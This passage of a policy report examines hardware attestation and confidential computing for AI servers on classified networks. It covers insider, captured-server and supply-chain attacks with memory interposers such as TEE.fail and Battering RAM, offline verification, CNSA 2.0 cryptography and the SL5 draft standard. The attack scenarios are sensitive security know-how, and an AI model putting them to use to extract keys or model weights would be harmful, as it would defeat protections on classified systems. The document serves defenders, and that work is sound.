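Anyone who attacks hardware in a guarded facility is probably an insider. The attacker would have to open a server, fit the interposer and restart the machine. TEE.fail would also require control of the operating system and somewhere to put a logic analyzer, which records the signals. Requiring two people to enter the machine room together makes all of this difficult if the second person pays attention.

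Auditors found unlocked racks at the NSA in 2016, even after Snowden's leaks, which is a reason not to assume that such rules are followed. An insider would need only a few minutes with an unlocked rack to fit a small interposer.

Even so, attestation works best in this setting. Guards keep interposers out, and memory encryption limits what an administrator can read remotely, so neither safeguard makes the other redundant. The published attacks therefore do little to weaken the supporters' case for using attestation in large classified data centers.

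These attacks weaken the case for attestation as a check on the government much more. The arrangements for sharing a key between an AI company and an agency assume that the agency cannot extract the key or weights from its own hardware. But the agency owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server apart without breaking any access rules. TEE.fail suggests that the equipment for extracting the key or weights might cost less than $1,000. The company could ask to have its own cleared employee present whenever someone opened a server, but it would then be relying on a person and a contract, as it does now.

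### On a captured server

A server in a vehicle or at a temporary base may have few guards, and an enemy who captures it can work on it for months. How much the enemy learns depends mainly on whether the server was running when captured and where its key service is.

If the server was off, its disk contains only encrypted weights. If it was running, the enemy would ordinarily have to cut the power to fit an interposer, and the server would lose the contents of its working memory. Intel's processors also derive a new memory key at each restart, so data saved before a restart would not help the enemy read memory written after it. Intel's encryption is meant to handle only one kind of physical attack, the capture of a single snapshot of encrypted memory.

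The enemy would therefore want to restart the server with the interposer in place and have it load the model again. If the key service is at a distant headquarters, someone there can refuse to release the key. But a server that must work without a connection needs a key service nearby, perhaps in the same rack, and the enemy would capture both. The key service would receive a valid report from an approved machine running approved software and release the key while the interposer recorded the result.

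Attestation is therefore weakest where no one guards the hardware, at least for a server that must operate on its own. In the field, encrypted storage and a key held elsewhere provide most of the protection, and an agency can use both without attestation. It could also send a smaller model, or one not trained on classified data, so that a capture would do less damage. Attestation can still reveal altered software before a capture, but an agency should not count on it to protect weights afterwards.

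### In hardware intercepted before delivery

An attacker who intercepts a server on its way to an agency can copy its keys or leave a device inside before sending it on. Neither would change a firmware hash, so the server could pass attestation from its first day onward. Elod, a user of Intel's support forum, raised the first possibility in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post that shows no replies. Elod pointed out that someone could extract a key months or years before installation, particularly from a secondhand processor.

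Battering RAM makes the second possibility more credible because its interposer can stay dormant during the start-up checks. The attacker would still have to switch it on, run software that uses it and get the results out of a building with no internet connection. A copied key would also be useless without a way to reach the key service. Interception is most dangerous when the attacker also has an insider or has planted malicious software in an update.

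The simplest defence is to open and inspect each server on arrival. An interposer that fits into a memory slot is visible to someone who knows what the slot should look like, though a device built into the motherboard would be harder to spot. The agency could also replace the keys. Johnson and colleagues describe Intel servers with several processors that generate random platform keys during setup, and whose owners can delete and replace those keys. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) suggests such a reset at deployment. The old key might remain a problem if the machine kept the same identity afterwards, and Sakurai leaves resettable identities to future work.

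### Which countermeasures people have tested

#### A list of owned machines

The best-developed defense against forged reports is for an agency to accept reports only from machines it owns. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, does this using the unique identifier in each CPU. The owner signs a certificate for each of its machines' identifiers, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches one of those certificates. An attacker with a key stolen from any other machine fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to an identifier the owner has not certified.

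Sakurai tested a prototype on an Intel TDX machine in Google's cloud and an SGX machine in Microsoft's, running each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check took about five milliseconds. The prototype also handled AMD reports and, through an emulator, Arm ones. These tests show that the method is fast and works with existing reports, but Sakurai did not mount a TEE.fail attack against it, so only the design argument supports its resistance to forgery.

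Intel has a similar system for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft of a standard format for it. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies the company, but appears not to offer it to other organizations. Chuang and colleagues also recommend accepting only CPUs known to be in secure places, and report that some blockchain projects are adopting this practice.

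A classified network is well suited to the method because the agency already has an inventory of its equipment. It could also list its GPUs by their device certificates, which would stop someone from passing off an outside GPU's report as coming from a listed one. The list doesn't protect against a physical attack on a listed machine, a case Sakurai excludes. An enemy with a captured server's key could forge reports that pass until somebody removes the server from the list.

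#### Tamper detection

An agency can also put seals on its servers, fit switches that detect an open case, or use an enclosure that erases keys when someone breaks in. These measures would be most useful in the field and during delivery, when nobody is watching. According to Sakurai, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, uses tamper-evident radio tags as one form of evidence.

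No one has published a test of physical protections such as seals and key-erasing enclosures against BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap or TEE.fail. A seal shows that someone opened a server but does not stop them, so it helps only if somebody inspects it before the server next receives a key. An enclosure that erases keys when tampered with could do more, but it would have to let in enough air to cool eight GPUs and let technicians replace failed parts.

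#### New memory protection

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is available now on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. It stores a check value of about 28 bits with each 64-byte line of memory. If an attacker alters a line at random, the chance that the check still passes is about:

1 / 2²⁸ ≈ 1 in 268 million

Intel says this mode gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. An attacker can still restore an old line of memory together with its old check value, because the two still match. The mode also doesn't stop the passive observation used in WireTap and TEE.fail, because the encryption remains deterministic. The check values take up space that the server would otherwise use to correct memory errors, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable.

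A full solution would need encryption that gives a different result each time, along with protection against replay. De Meulemeester's slides describe such strong cryptography as "abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm" and give the alternative of building the memory into the processor package, which limits how much memory there can be. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors through an update. An agency that buys AI servers today will therefore probably need to protect them physically for as long as it uses them.

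## Whether attestation can work on a disconnected network

Attestation can work without an internet connection if someone regularly carries fresh data into the classified network. A server's chips can measure software and sign a report on their own. But the verifier needs current lists of the keys the chip maker has withdrawn and the firmware versions with known flaws, and both lists keep changing after the server arrives.

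Commercial services usually get this information over the internet. In the NIST prototype, Bartock and colleagues set the key broker to contact Intel Trust Authority at a public web address, which a server on an air-gapped network cannot reach. Intel's service is optional, though. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, any party with the necessary data can verify a TDX report in any location.

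### What has to cross the boundary

| Item | Purpose | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Local verifier | Checks the reports | With software updates |
| Certificate chains | Connect each chip's key to its maker's root key | With new hardware and, for CPUs, some firmware updates |
| Revocation lists | Name the certificates that the chip maker has withdrawn | At any time |
| Firmware security levels | Show which firmware versions have known flaws | When the chip maker fixes a flaw |
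| Reference values | Give the approved measurements | With every firmware or software update |

Chip makers sign the certificates and lists, so the verifier can detect changes made in transit. A courier could still withhold a new list or deliver an old one. The verifier should refuse any list older than the one it already has, and it needs a clock that an intruder cannot turn back.

### What the chip makers document for offline use

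#### Intel

Intel publishes the most detailed instructions. Its caching service keeps the data on a local server, which Intel says removes the dependence on its own services. That is true during the check, but someone still has to fill the cache. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes an offline mode in which staff do this by hand.

Each server first has to register with Intel. It produces a platform manifest, a file that describes its processors and contains their shared keys, encrypted for Intel's registration service. Staff copy the file to a computer with internet access, send it to Intel and bring back the certificates. They must keep the manifest, because the server will not normally produce the same one again. If they lose it, they must reset the server's keys and start over.

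An agency can register a new server before the server holds anything classified. Later registrations are more awkward because a file has to leave a classified machine, which would normally require a review. Replacing a processor or applying some firmware fixes triggers a new registration. Intel tries to release security fixes for this technology twice a year.

A patched server cannot prove its new security level until the new certificates arrive. If media cross the boundary once a week, the server could wait up to two weeks, one for the manifest to leave and another for the certificates to return. A verifier that required the new level immediately would reject the server during that wait, even though the patch had made it safer, so the agency needs a grace period long enough for the round trip.

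Routine updates are much easier. Intel's verification data expire 30 days after download, but staff can fetch replacements with an empty list of machines, so no information about the agency's servers has to leave the network.

#### AMD

AMD's process also involves a round trip. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, documentation from the confidential computing software vendor Anjuna, describes the process for Anjuna's product. The disconnected server generates a description of the certificates it needs. Staff use this description on a connected computer to fetch the certificates from AMD, then install them on the server. The verifier keeps its own copy of the revocation list.

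AMD ties a chip's signing key to its firmware version, so staff may have to fetch another certificate after an update. Anjuna's instructions show that offline checking is practical for AMD's CPUs, but they do not cover the GPUs in an AI server.

#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's GPUs do not need a registration step, because the verifier gets the certificate chain from the GPU and its driver. However, Gu and colleagues found that the verifier then contacts NVIDIA to check whether each certificate is still valid and to download reference values, which makes attestation difficult on a disconnected network.

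Despite its name, the local verifier shown in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* depends on NVIDIA's cloud. It does the comparison on the customer's machine but gets the reference values and certificate status from the cloud. Intel describes the same dependence when its own service uses a local NVIDIA verifier. If an agency installed either one on an air-gapped network without further changes, attestation would fail.

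NVIDIA offers a product called Trust Outpost for air-gapped systems. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as storing both kinds of data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, and the public description does not cover how they refresh the stored data.

The refresh matters because NVIDIA's status service covers only the certificates named in a request, whereas a revocation list identifies every revoked certificate. An agency with 1,000 GPUs may therefore need a saved response for each GPU's identity certificate, and the requests would reveal which GPUs it owned. The agency should settle this with NVIDIA before buying.

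#### Claims from security vendors

Fortanix advertises a complete product for disconnected networks. Shaik writes that it can verify CPUs and GPUs offline and that its trust infrastructure stays entirely inside the classified boundary. The verification could well happen there, but information about keys Intel has revoked or new firmware NVIDIA has approved has to come from outside, so the product cannot stay current if it is entirely self-contained.

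Fortanix's *DCAP Offline Attestation* gives setup instructions for the company's key manager, which runs in Intel SGX. This is evidence that Fortanix supports offline checks for that product, but it does not show that the combined CPU and GPU check works on a classified network. There appears to be no independent public test of whether it does.

### How long a revoked machine can pass

Suppose a chip maker revokes a server's signing key on day 1, just after an agency has downloaded the revocation list and carried it into its disconnected network. The agency carries in a new list every seven days, on days 8, 15 and so on, and the verifier installs it on arrival. Each list is valid for 30 days.

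If the verifier's list is more than seven days old, a strict policy makes the verifier reject every server, while a lenient policy lets it keep using the list until the list expires.

| Deliveries missed | Revoked machine passes: strict | Revoked machine passes: lenient | Good machines blocked: strict | Good machines blocked: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 7 days | None | None |
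| Day 8 | 7 days | 14 days | 7 days | None |
| Days 8 and 15 | 7 days | 21 days | 14 days | None |
| Days 8, 15 and 22 | 7 days | 28 days | 21 days | None |
| Days 8, 15, 22 and 29 | 7 days | 30 days | 28 days | 5 days |

If *A* is the greatest age the policy allows and *m* is the number of deliveries missed in a row, the longest time the revoked machine can pass, in days, is:

min(A, 7 × (m + 1))

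The policies differ only when a delivery is missed. The strict policy then gives more protection, but it also blocks every healthy server that tries to attest. Servers already running would normally continue. If each server restarts once every 30 days and the restarts are evenly spread, a missed delivery would leave 7/30 of the fleet, or about 23%, without the model by day 15. Operators could postpone planned restarts, but servers that crashed would still be blocked.

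A 14-day limit seems a reasonable compromise for this schedule. It tolerates one missed delivery and stops the revoked machine within two weeks, even if an insider deliberately holds back the media. Under the lenient policy, that insider could keep the machine passing for 30 days.

The limit has to allow for time spent in transit. If security staff take two days to scan the media, each list is two days old when it arrives. A seven-day limit would then block every server for the last two days of each cycle, so the strict limit would have to be nine days.

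These figures also assume that the revoked machine tries to attest again. A machine that received the model's key just before the day 8 delivery could keep running until its next restart, around day 38, even under the strict policy. To prevent this, the agency should make every running server attest again when a new list arrives, and shut down any that fail.

The expiry dates in verification data are a poor guide to how long an agency should accept it. The sample root revocation list in Intel's setup instructions dates from April 2023 and was valid for a year, although Intel says its verification data is currently valid for 30 days. An agency that relied on a list for the full year might not learn for many months that one of Intel's intermediate certificates had been revoked.

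An agency can stop trusting one of its own machines without waiting for the chip maker. If guards find that someone has opened a server, an official can remove it from the list of approved machines the same day. The chip maker's lists matter mainly for problems the agency could not discover itself, such as a theft at the factory.

### Keeping reference values current

Reference values for chip firmware have to come from the manufacturer. Inside the network, the agency can calculate the values for its own software image and the model's weights, so less data has to cross the boundary.

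Timing causes most of the practical difficulty. A firmware update and its reference values should travel on the same media. If the values arrive one delivery later, any server that staff patch immediately will fail attestation for a week. Staff can catch missing values by testing each delivery on a spare server first.

Old values cause the opposite problem, because a server with outdated firmware will keep passing attestation until someone removes the approval. The agency could approve both the current version and the previous one, so that it can reverse a faulty update. If the previous version has a serious flaw, the agency could withdraw its approval early. Two people should approve every change to the list.

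The IETF wiki page *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* notes that NVIDIA's reference-value service sends no instructions about how long to keep a stored copy, so each customer has to choose. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the manifests for its network devices follow a draft IETF format. If the format changes, a verifier that stays on an isolated network for years may eventually be unable to read new manifests.

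### Who should hold the root keys

Even with a local verifier, trust in a report depends on a root key that belongs to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Anyone who controlled that key could certify a fake chip. The government could accept this risk, give each machine an additional identity of its own, or replace the companies' root keys.

| Arrangement | Effect if someone steals a chip maker's root key | Who can disqualify a machine | Work for the government |
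|---|---|---|---|
| Company roots only | The thief can certify fake machines | The chip maker, or the agency through its own block list | Little |
| Company roots and a government-issued identity | The thief also needs a key that the government has certified | The chip maker or the government | Enrolling every machine |
| Government-controlled roots | The thief cannot certify a machine | The government | Certifying every chip and adapting the verifier |

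The second row depends on what the government certifies. If it certifies an identifier in the CPU, as Sakurai's system does, a thief with Intel's root key could still issue a false certificate containing an approved identifier. To protect against this, the government would have to certify a separate key, perhaps in the server's TPM, and require the server to use both keys.

Replacing the companies' roots would be harder. An agency could check each chip's certificate once, on delivery, and then certify the chip's public key under a government root. NVIDIA's device identity key is permanent, so doing this once might be enough for a GPU. CPU keys can change with firmware updates, so the agency would have to repeat the process when they do. No public source describes a government root for commercial AI chips.

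Replacing a manufacturer's root key would also have limited benefit, because the manufacturer would still design the chips and sign the firmware. A government that distrusted theManufacturer would still have much the same reason to worry. Adding a separate government identity offers most of the benefit for much less work, and many agencies already issue certificates to their devices.

#### The NSA as National Manager

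The NSA would probably make the final decision about roots. NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), makes the agency's director, as National Manager, the cryptologic authority for these systems. The director can approve security products, set, in consultation with CNSS, minimum standards for protecting cryptographic material, and run facilities that supply keys and identities.

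The National Manager also sets requirements through CNSS for the devices that move data between networks of different classification. The NSA could therefore influence both the keys that a verifier trusts and the route its updates take. The memorandum does not direct the agency to use these powers for attestation.

The Department of War plans to create a new root in 2027 for the certificate system it uses for ordinary identities, according to *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a presentation for the NSA (Stern, 2026). The new root would use signatures that should resist quantum computers. It could presumably also certify a separate key in each AI server, although the presentation doesn't mention this use.

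### The approved cryptography

Attestation on a classified network also has to use government-approved algorithms, as required by CNSS Policy 15 (CNSSP-15). CNSS has replaced the 2016 edition, *Use of Public Standards for Secure Information Sharing* (CNSS, 2016), but the newer text has been hard to find. In the online discussion *Updates to the CNSA 2.0 FAQ*, Mattsson (2025) asked for a public copy because the CNSS website still had the 2016 version.

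NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the best public account, explains that the policy now requires this suite, known as CNSA 2.0. The suite replaces RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most current systems use for signatures and key exchange, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both.

| Task | Approved algorithm | Use in attestation |
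|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | ML-DSA-87 | Reports, certificates and revocation lists |
| Signing firmware and software | ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS | Updates and boot checks |
| Key exchange | ML-KEM-1024 | Delivering a model's decryption key |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Measurements |
| Encryption | AES-256 | Stored model weights |

LMS and XMSS are approved only for signing software and firmware, so a chip could not use them to sign its attestation reports.

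#### The 2027 date

From 1 January 2027, all new acquisitions for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 "unless otherwise noted". The acquisition rule therefore applies by default to any AI server that an agency buys for these systems on or after that date, but not to earlier purchases. Agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support the suite by the end of 2030, and the algorithms become mandatory a year later, again with room for exceptions.

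The rules for product evaluation change more gradually. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) oversees evaluations of commercial security products for these systems. According to *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, a summary by the testing laboratory atsec, NIAP will accept products that meet only the older CNSA 1.0 until the end of 2027, and will require CNSA 2.0 for every cryptographic function in evaluations that begin in 2028. A product could therefore enter evaluation in 2027 without meeting the default rule for new purchases, and an agency would need to check whether an exception covered it.

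A separate White House order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), causes some confusion about dates. It sets policy for moving federal systems to quantum-resistant cryptography. Its planning guidance for agencies excludes national security systems, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*, so the rule to check for a classified AI server is CNSSP-15.

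#### What current hardware uses

Current attestation hardware mostly uses the older algorithms. Intel says its SGX and TDX attestation is based on ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm. Intel's sample root revocation list also uses SHA-256, which does not meet even CNSA 1.0's requirement for SHA-384. AMD's SEV-SNP reports and NVIDIA's GPU reports use ECDSA too, and TPMs generally sign with ECDSA or RSA.

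CNSA 2.0 very likely covers these signatures, because the NSA applies it to all products that use public-standard algorithms in national security systems. Ericsson observed in *Comments on CNSA 2.0 drafts* (2025) that secure boot and remote attestation rely on the suite's certificate profile. That profile covers revocation lists as well as certificates, and Jenkins was still revising it in July (*CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile*, 2026).

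An agency might argue that attestation is only an extra check on a system that already has approved protection. That argument is weaker if attestation decides who receives a model's key, because the attestation's signature is then part of the protection. To meet a requirement that began in 2027, an agency would probably need new hardware or an exception from the NSA.

The standards are adding post-quantum algorithms, but these changes don't upgrade chips already in servers. Version 1.4 of SPDM, the protocol family that NVIDIA's driver and GPU use to agree on keys, added ML-DSA and ML-KEM in 2025. The Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, has drafted similar additions. Signature size is one obstacle for small components, since an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common ECDSA signature.

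Buyers should ask about the root of trust. The NSA warns that the algorithm for checking firmware signatures often cannot be changed during a system's life. Stern advised making sure that all new hardware can at least move to full quantum resistance later, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root. A server without one might need replacing by the end of 2030.

#### Why a partial upgrade leaves a gap

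Delivering a model's key is the more urgent problem. In the NIST prototype, an RSA key protects the broker's reply. An intruder could record that exchange now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. An intruder who also had a copy of the encrypted weights could then read the model. This matters most for a model trained on secrets that will still be sensitive in ten or twenty years. Using ML-KEM-1024 to deliver the key would address the risk, and agencies could make that change in software without waiting for new attestation chips.

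An attacker forging an attestation report, by contrast, needs a working quantum computer while the verifier still accepts the old signature. The NSA does not know when such a machine will exist, and experts disagree. An agency therefore has some time to replace its hardware, but gradual replacement gives little protection until it is nearly complete.

Stern explained the difference with a network in which 99% of devices have upgraded. Communication is safe when both ends have new encryption, which is true of about 98% of pairs:

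0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

Identity does not improve in the same way, because an attacker can impersonate one of the devices that still use old signatures to all the others. If a key service accepts new signatures from 990 servers and old ones from ten, an attacker who can forge the old kind only has to impersonate one of the ten. A government certificate with a modern signature would not help if the server's own key still used ECDSA.

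In *CNSA 2.0 and the Future of Security*, Stern (2025) expected old and new certificates to coexist during the transition, so most agencies will have this gap for a while. An agency could reduce it by limiting the older servers to less sensitive models, then removing their approval as it replaces them.

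## What has been proposed for the highest security levels

The most detailed hardware requirements published for top-level AI security come from a private task force and are not binding on any agency. The nearest government equivalent, a July 2026 NIST draft, discusses hardware roots of trust and confidential computing but does not mention attestation.

### From the AI Action Plan to NIST's draft

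The official work began with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which has an item on high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence community. According to the full text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), agencies will probably use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data, so the data centers must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

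The item recommends writing new technical standards for these data centers and helping agencies adopt classified computing environments. The Department of Defense, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would lead the work on the standards. The item does not mention attestation or a deadline. A separate item directs the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, which could one day set rules for levels above Secret.

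NIST's contribution, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), appeared a year later as the draft of Special Publication 800-239. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and lists the threats that AI adds. The draft cites the Action Plan's call for standards, but it covers AI data centers in general and does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, an audit dated 27 August 2026, counts the draft as an intermediate output. It also reports that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons has launched its first enterprise cloud for Secret nuclear data.

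#### The threats it lists

Guo and Tomlinson describe 14 threats and challenges, and attestation could help with several. They rank attacks on firmware among the most significant, because firmware runs beneath the operating system and, if altered, can survive a reinstallation or a new disk. A particular worry is the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server that lets administrators restart and repair it remotely. The controller can install firmware and control how the server boots, so an intruder who takes it over could change the boot process without entering the building.

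They also cover insiders who steal models, and what they call a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators want protection from malicious code the other two might introduce. The Department of War and its AI suppliers have a version of this problem.

Attestation would do little against other threats on the list. A defective chip can make arithmetic errors without reporting them, and researchers have corrupted GPU memory to make a model less accurate. In both cases, the approved software would have started normally, so its measurements would match the expected values.

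#### What it recommends

The chapter on remedies offers "possible solutions" and sets no requirements. The three paragraphs on hardware security are in a section on zero trust, the principle that a system should check every user, device and request, including those already inside the network.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a hardware root of trust as a component that verifies software before it runs and protects cryptographic keys, and they consider it effective against attacks on boot firmware. They give the TPM as an example, although a TPM only records measurements. They describe confidential computing as keeping data encrypted and isolated from anyone unauthorized, including the data center's operators. That is a stronger claim than Bartock and colleagues made in NIST's other 2026 draft.

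Guo and Tomlinson leave out the attestation step. They do not cite Bartock and colleagues, who had demonstrated it two months earlier. They may have left it for later, since they present the draft as groundwork for future guidelines, and they also leave buildings, supply chains and staff to a related project. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that NIST opposes attestation, but nobody could use the current text to justify requiring it.

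Some other suggestions would work well alongside attestation. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to approve a model before it goes into production, and an agency could enforce that decision by releasing keys only for approved versions. They also say some high-security data centers could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

#### What happens to the draft next

NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. In late August, the publication history for Guo and Tomlinson listed only the July draft, and it is unclear whether NIST has revised it since.

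A final version would be voluntary, but it could still become a contract requirement, as earlier NIST publications did, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). One possible route is section 1513 of the defense act, in which Congress ordered an AI security framework. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, that framework will also go into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's program for assessing its contractors' security. If officials drew on the NIST draft for the framework, they would have to add any attestation requirement themselves.

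### RAND's five security levels

The NIST draft does not specify how strong an attacker a data center should be able to stop. In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues had proposed a scale of five security levels (SLs), based on the strongest attacker a system could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
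| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The attacker at SL5 is comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, up to $1 billion, years to work, and access that a state has built up over decades. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of the report its chief executive co-wrote, cites 38 ways to attack. The researchers estimated how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker.

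According to SecurityWeek, the measures needed against the strongest attackers include completely isolated networks and confidential computing hardware, which can decrypt weights for processing without ever letting the decrypted weights leave it. SecurityWeek reports that putting all the measures in place could take five years. RAND's proposal for defending against the most capable states therefore combines isolation with secure hardware, whereas people debating classified networks often treat isolation as a reason not to need the hardware.

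In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scale to the know-how behind AI systems, with 44 kinds of attack and five more levels. No check on a server would prevent someone from giving away a valuable technique in a short conversation. Attestation is better suited to protecting weights because they are files that an owner can encrypt.

### A draft standard for SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, calls for a national effort to reach the top level (SL5). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make it possible for AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

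Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. Contributors include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, and the chief executive of Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing services. The group notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. This version, 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

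#### The isolated network

The draft describes an air-gapped network with "Weight Enclaves" inside it. Every machine that handles the most valuable weights is in one of these enclaves, which run only signed and tested code. Staff cannot write and run programs there interactively.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The minimum time to steal a model through that link is:

time = size of the weights / outgoing rate

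If the weights take up one terabyte and the link carries 10 kilobytes a second, copying them would take 100 million seconds, or just over three years. The same link could carry about 2,500 tokens a second, at four bytes each, which might be enough for 50 people using the model at once. A link 100 times faster would serve far more people but would allow the weights to be copied in under 12 days. These figures are only an illustration, because Thiergart and colleagues do not set a rate.

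A limit like this does not depend on a chip maker's keys, and it still works if an intruder controls the servers inside. An agency could use it with or without attestation. It would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, and it is less useful for a small model, whose weights an intruder could send out quickly even over a slow link.

#### The requirements for accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues write their requirements as an overlay on the NIST catalog, which CNSS also uses for national security systems. The hardware requirements apply to accelerators inside the Weight Enclaves.

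| NIST control | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|
| IA-3 | Accelerators can prove their identity and configuration to a remote party, and authenticate one another without relying on the host |
| SI-7(9) and SI-7(10) | Accelerators verify their own boot process and reject firmware the manufacturer has not signed |
| SI-7(15) | Accelerators run only signed code, including the small programs that carry out each step of a model's work |
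| SC-8(1) | Links between accelerators encrypt all data |
| SC-28(3) | A separate secure component holds the accelerator's keys, out of the host's reach |
| SC-49 | The accelerator decides whether the host can read its memory, and the host cannot override it |
| SR-9 | Tamper protection covers every place where data is readable |

CNSS already selects several of these controls, including the two for the boot process, but the SL5 draft makes their requirements stricter. For example, an SL5 accelerator has to store its boot measurements so that a remote party can check them. An agency could adopt some of this list by tightening controls it already applies, but it would have to add SC-49.

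The requirement for signed code goes further than what most attestation systems require. Thiergart and colleagues worry that a compromised host could run a series of individually approved operations in an order that leaks data. They suggest having firmware check the order, or combining operations into larger programs and verifying each program as a whole. They also ask for continuous attestation with a log that reveals tampering. It is an open question whether such checks are feasible for ordinary training and use.

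#### What current chips lack

Thiergart and colleagues do not think current commercial accelerators meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a trusted execution environment on the CPU to isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code, while the draft would require the accelerator to do both. The draft would also require protection against physical attack, which the chip makers do not promise.

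Buyers would have to request the missing features before chip makers finish their designs, years before delivery. An agency that required everything on the SL5 list today might find no product that qualifies. It could more easily require what Blackwell already supports and announce that a later generation must have the rest.

Much of the draft also comes from government practice. Its secure areas follow the construction rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, and its five levels of staff vetting try to approximate security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company's vetting can be good enough, and they note that government buyers can get stronger network encryption equipment. A Top Secret facility may already exceed the draft's requirements for staff and buildings, so adopting the draft would mainly add requirements for the chips.

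#### Checking the model as well

The SL5 hardware requirements deal much more with which code may run than with how an outsider could check which model is running. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI models, recommends that NIST and CAISI develop voluntary standards for attesting the model and its standing instructions and for checking the integrity of the weights. This is close to what an agency would need to confirm that a supplier's model is the version the agency tested.

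### Gaps in existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank report from February 2026, looked for gaps in the most widely used standards, including the NIST catalog and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It considered data centers that train frontier models and have a single owner and a single user. Its main finding is that these standards work well for the systems they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

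Four of its six gaps are directly relevant to attestation:

- Accelerators, network cards, switches and their firmware all add to what an operator has to trust. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little power to demand changes.
- The systems that manage servers, including baseboard management controllers, can spread a compromise across a whole cluster.
- Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Existing standards do not protect them well enough.
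- Physical attacks matter more when the attacker is a state, and data center standards outside classified work rarely include enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

The point about checkpoints applies to any agency that trains a model further on classified data. Even if a key service kept the original weights from unapproved servers, a thief could take an unencrypted checkpoint from the storage system. The agency would have to encrypt every checkpoint and release its key only to approved servers.

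The SL5 draft depends on customers influencing chip designs, so the lack of buying power is a problem. One agency might not be able to influence them alone. The Department of War, the intelligence agencies and several AI companies would have a better chance if they asked for the same features.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for AI. It also wants operators to treat checkpoint storage and management networks as highly privileged systems, and to vet firmware suppliers. The executive summary of its report does not recommend attestation or confidential computing. The report is about training, but most AI on classified networks will probably be finished models answering questions, so some of its concerns about very large training clusters matter less there.

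### The proposals side by side

The table compares the NIST draft, the SL5 draft and the recommendations in the think tank's executive summary. None of the three binds a classified network, so "required" means only that a system would need the feature to meet the proposal. RAND's 2024 report has no separate column because the SL5 draft turns the report's top security level into specific controls.

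| Measure | Guo and Tomlinson (NIST) | Thiergart and colleagues (SL5) | Foundation for American Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested boot of the host server | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Attested accelerators | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Memory encryption | Recommended | Required outside the accelerator | Absent |
| Weights released only to approved machines | Absent | Recommended | Absent |
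| Offline verifier | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tamper protection | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Supply-chain checks | Absent | Required | Recommended |

For the host's boot process at SL5 (the first row), Thiergart and colleagues point to the existing CNSS controls, which require verification but not attestation. They have less need for host attestation because they want an accelerator that stays secure even when the host is compromised. An agency using today's NVIDIA chips could not do without host attestation, because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU.

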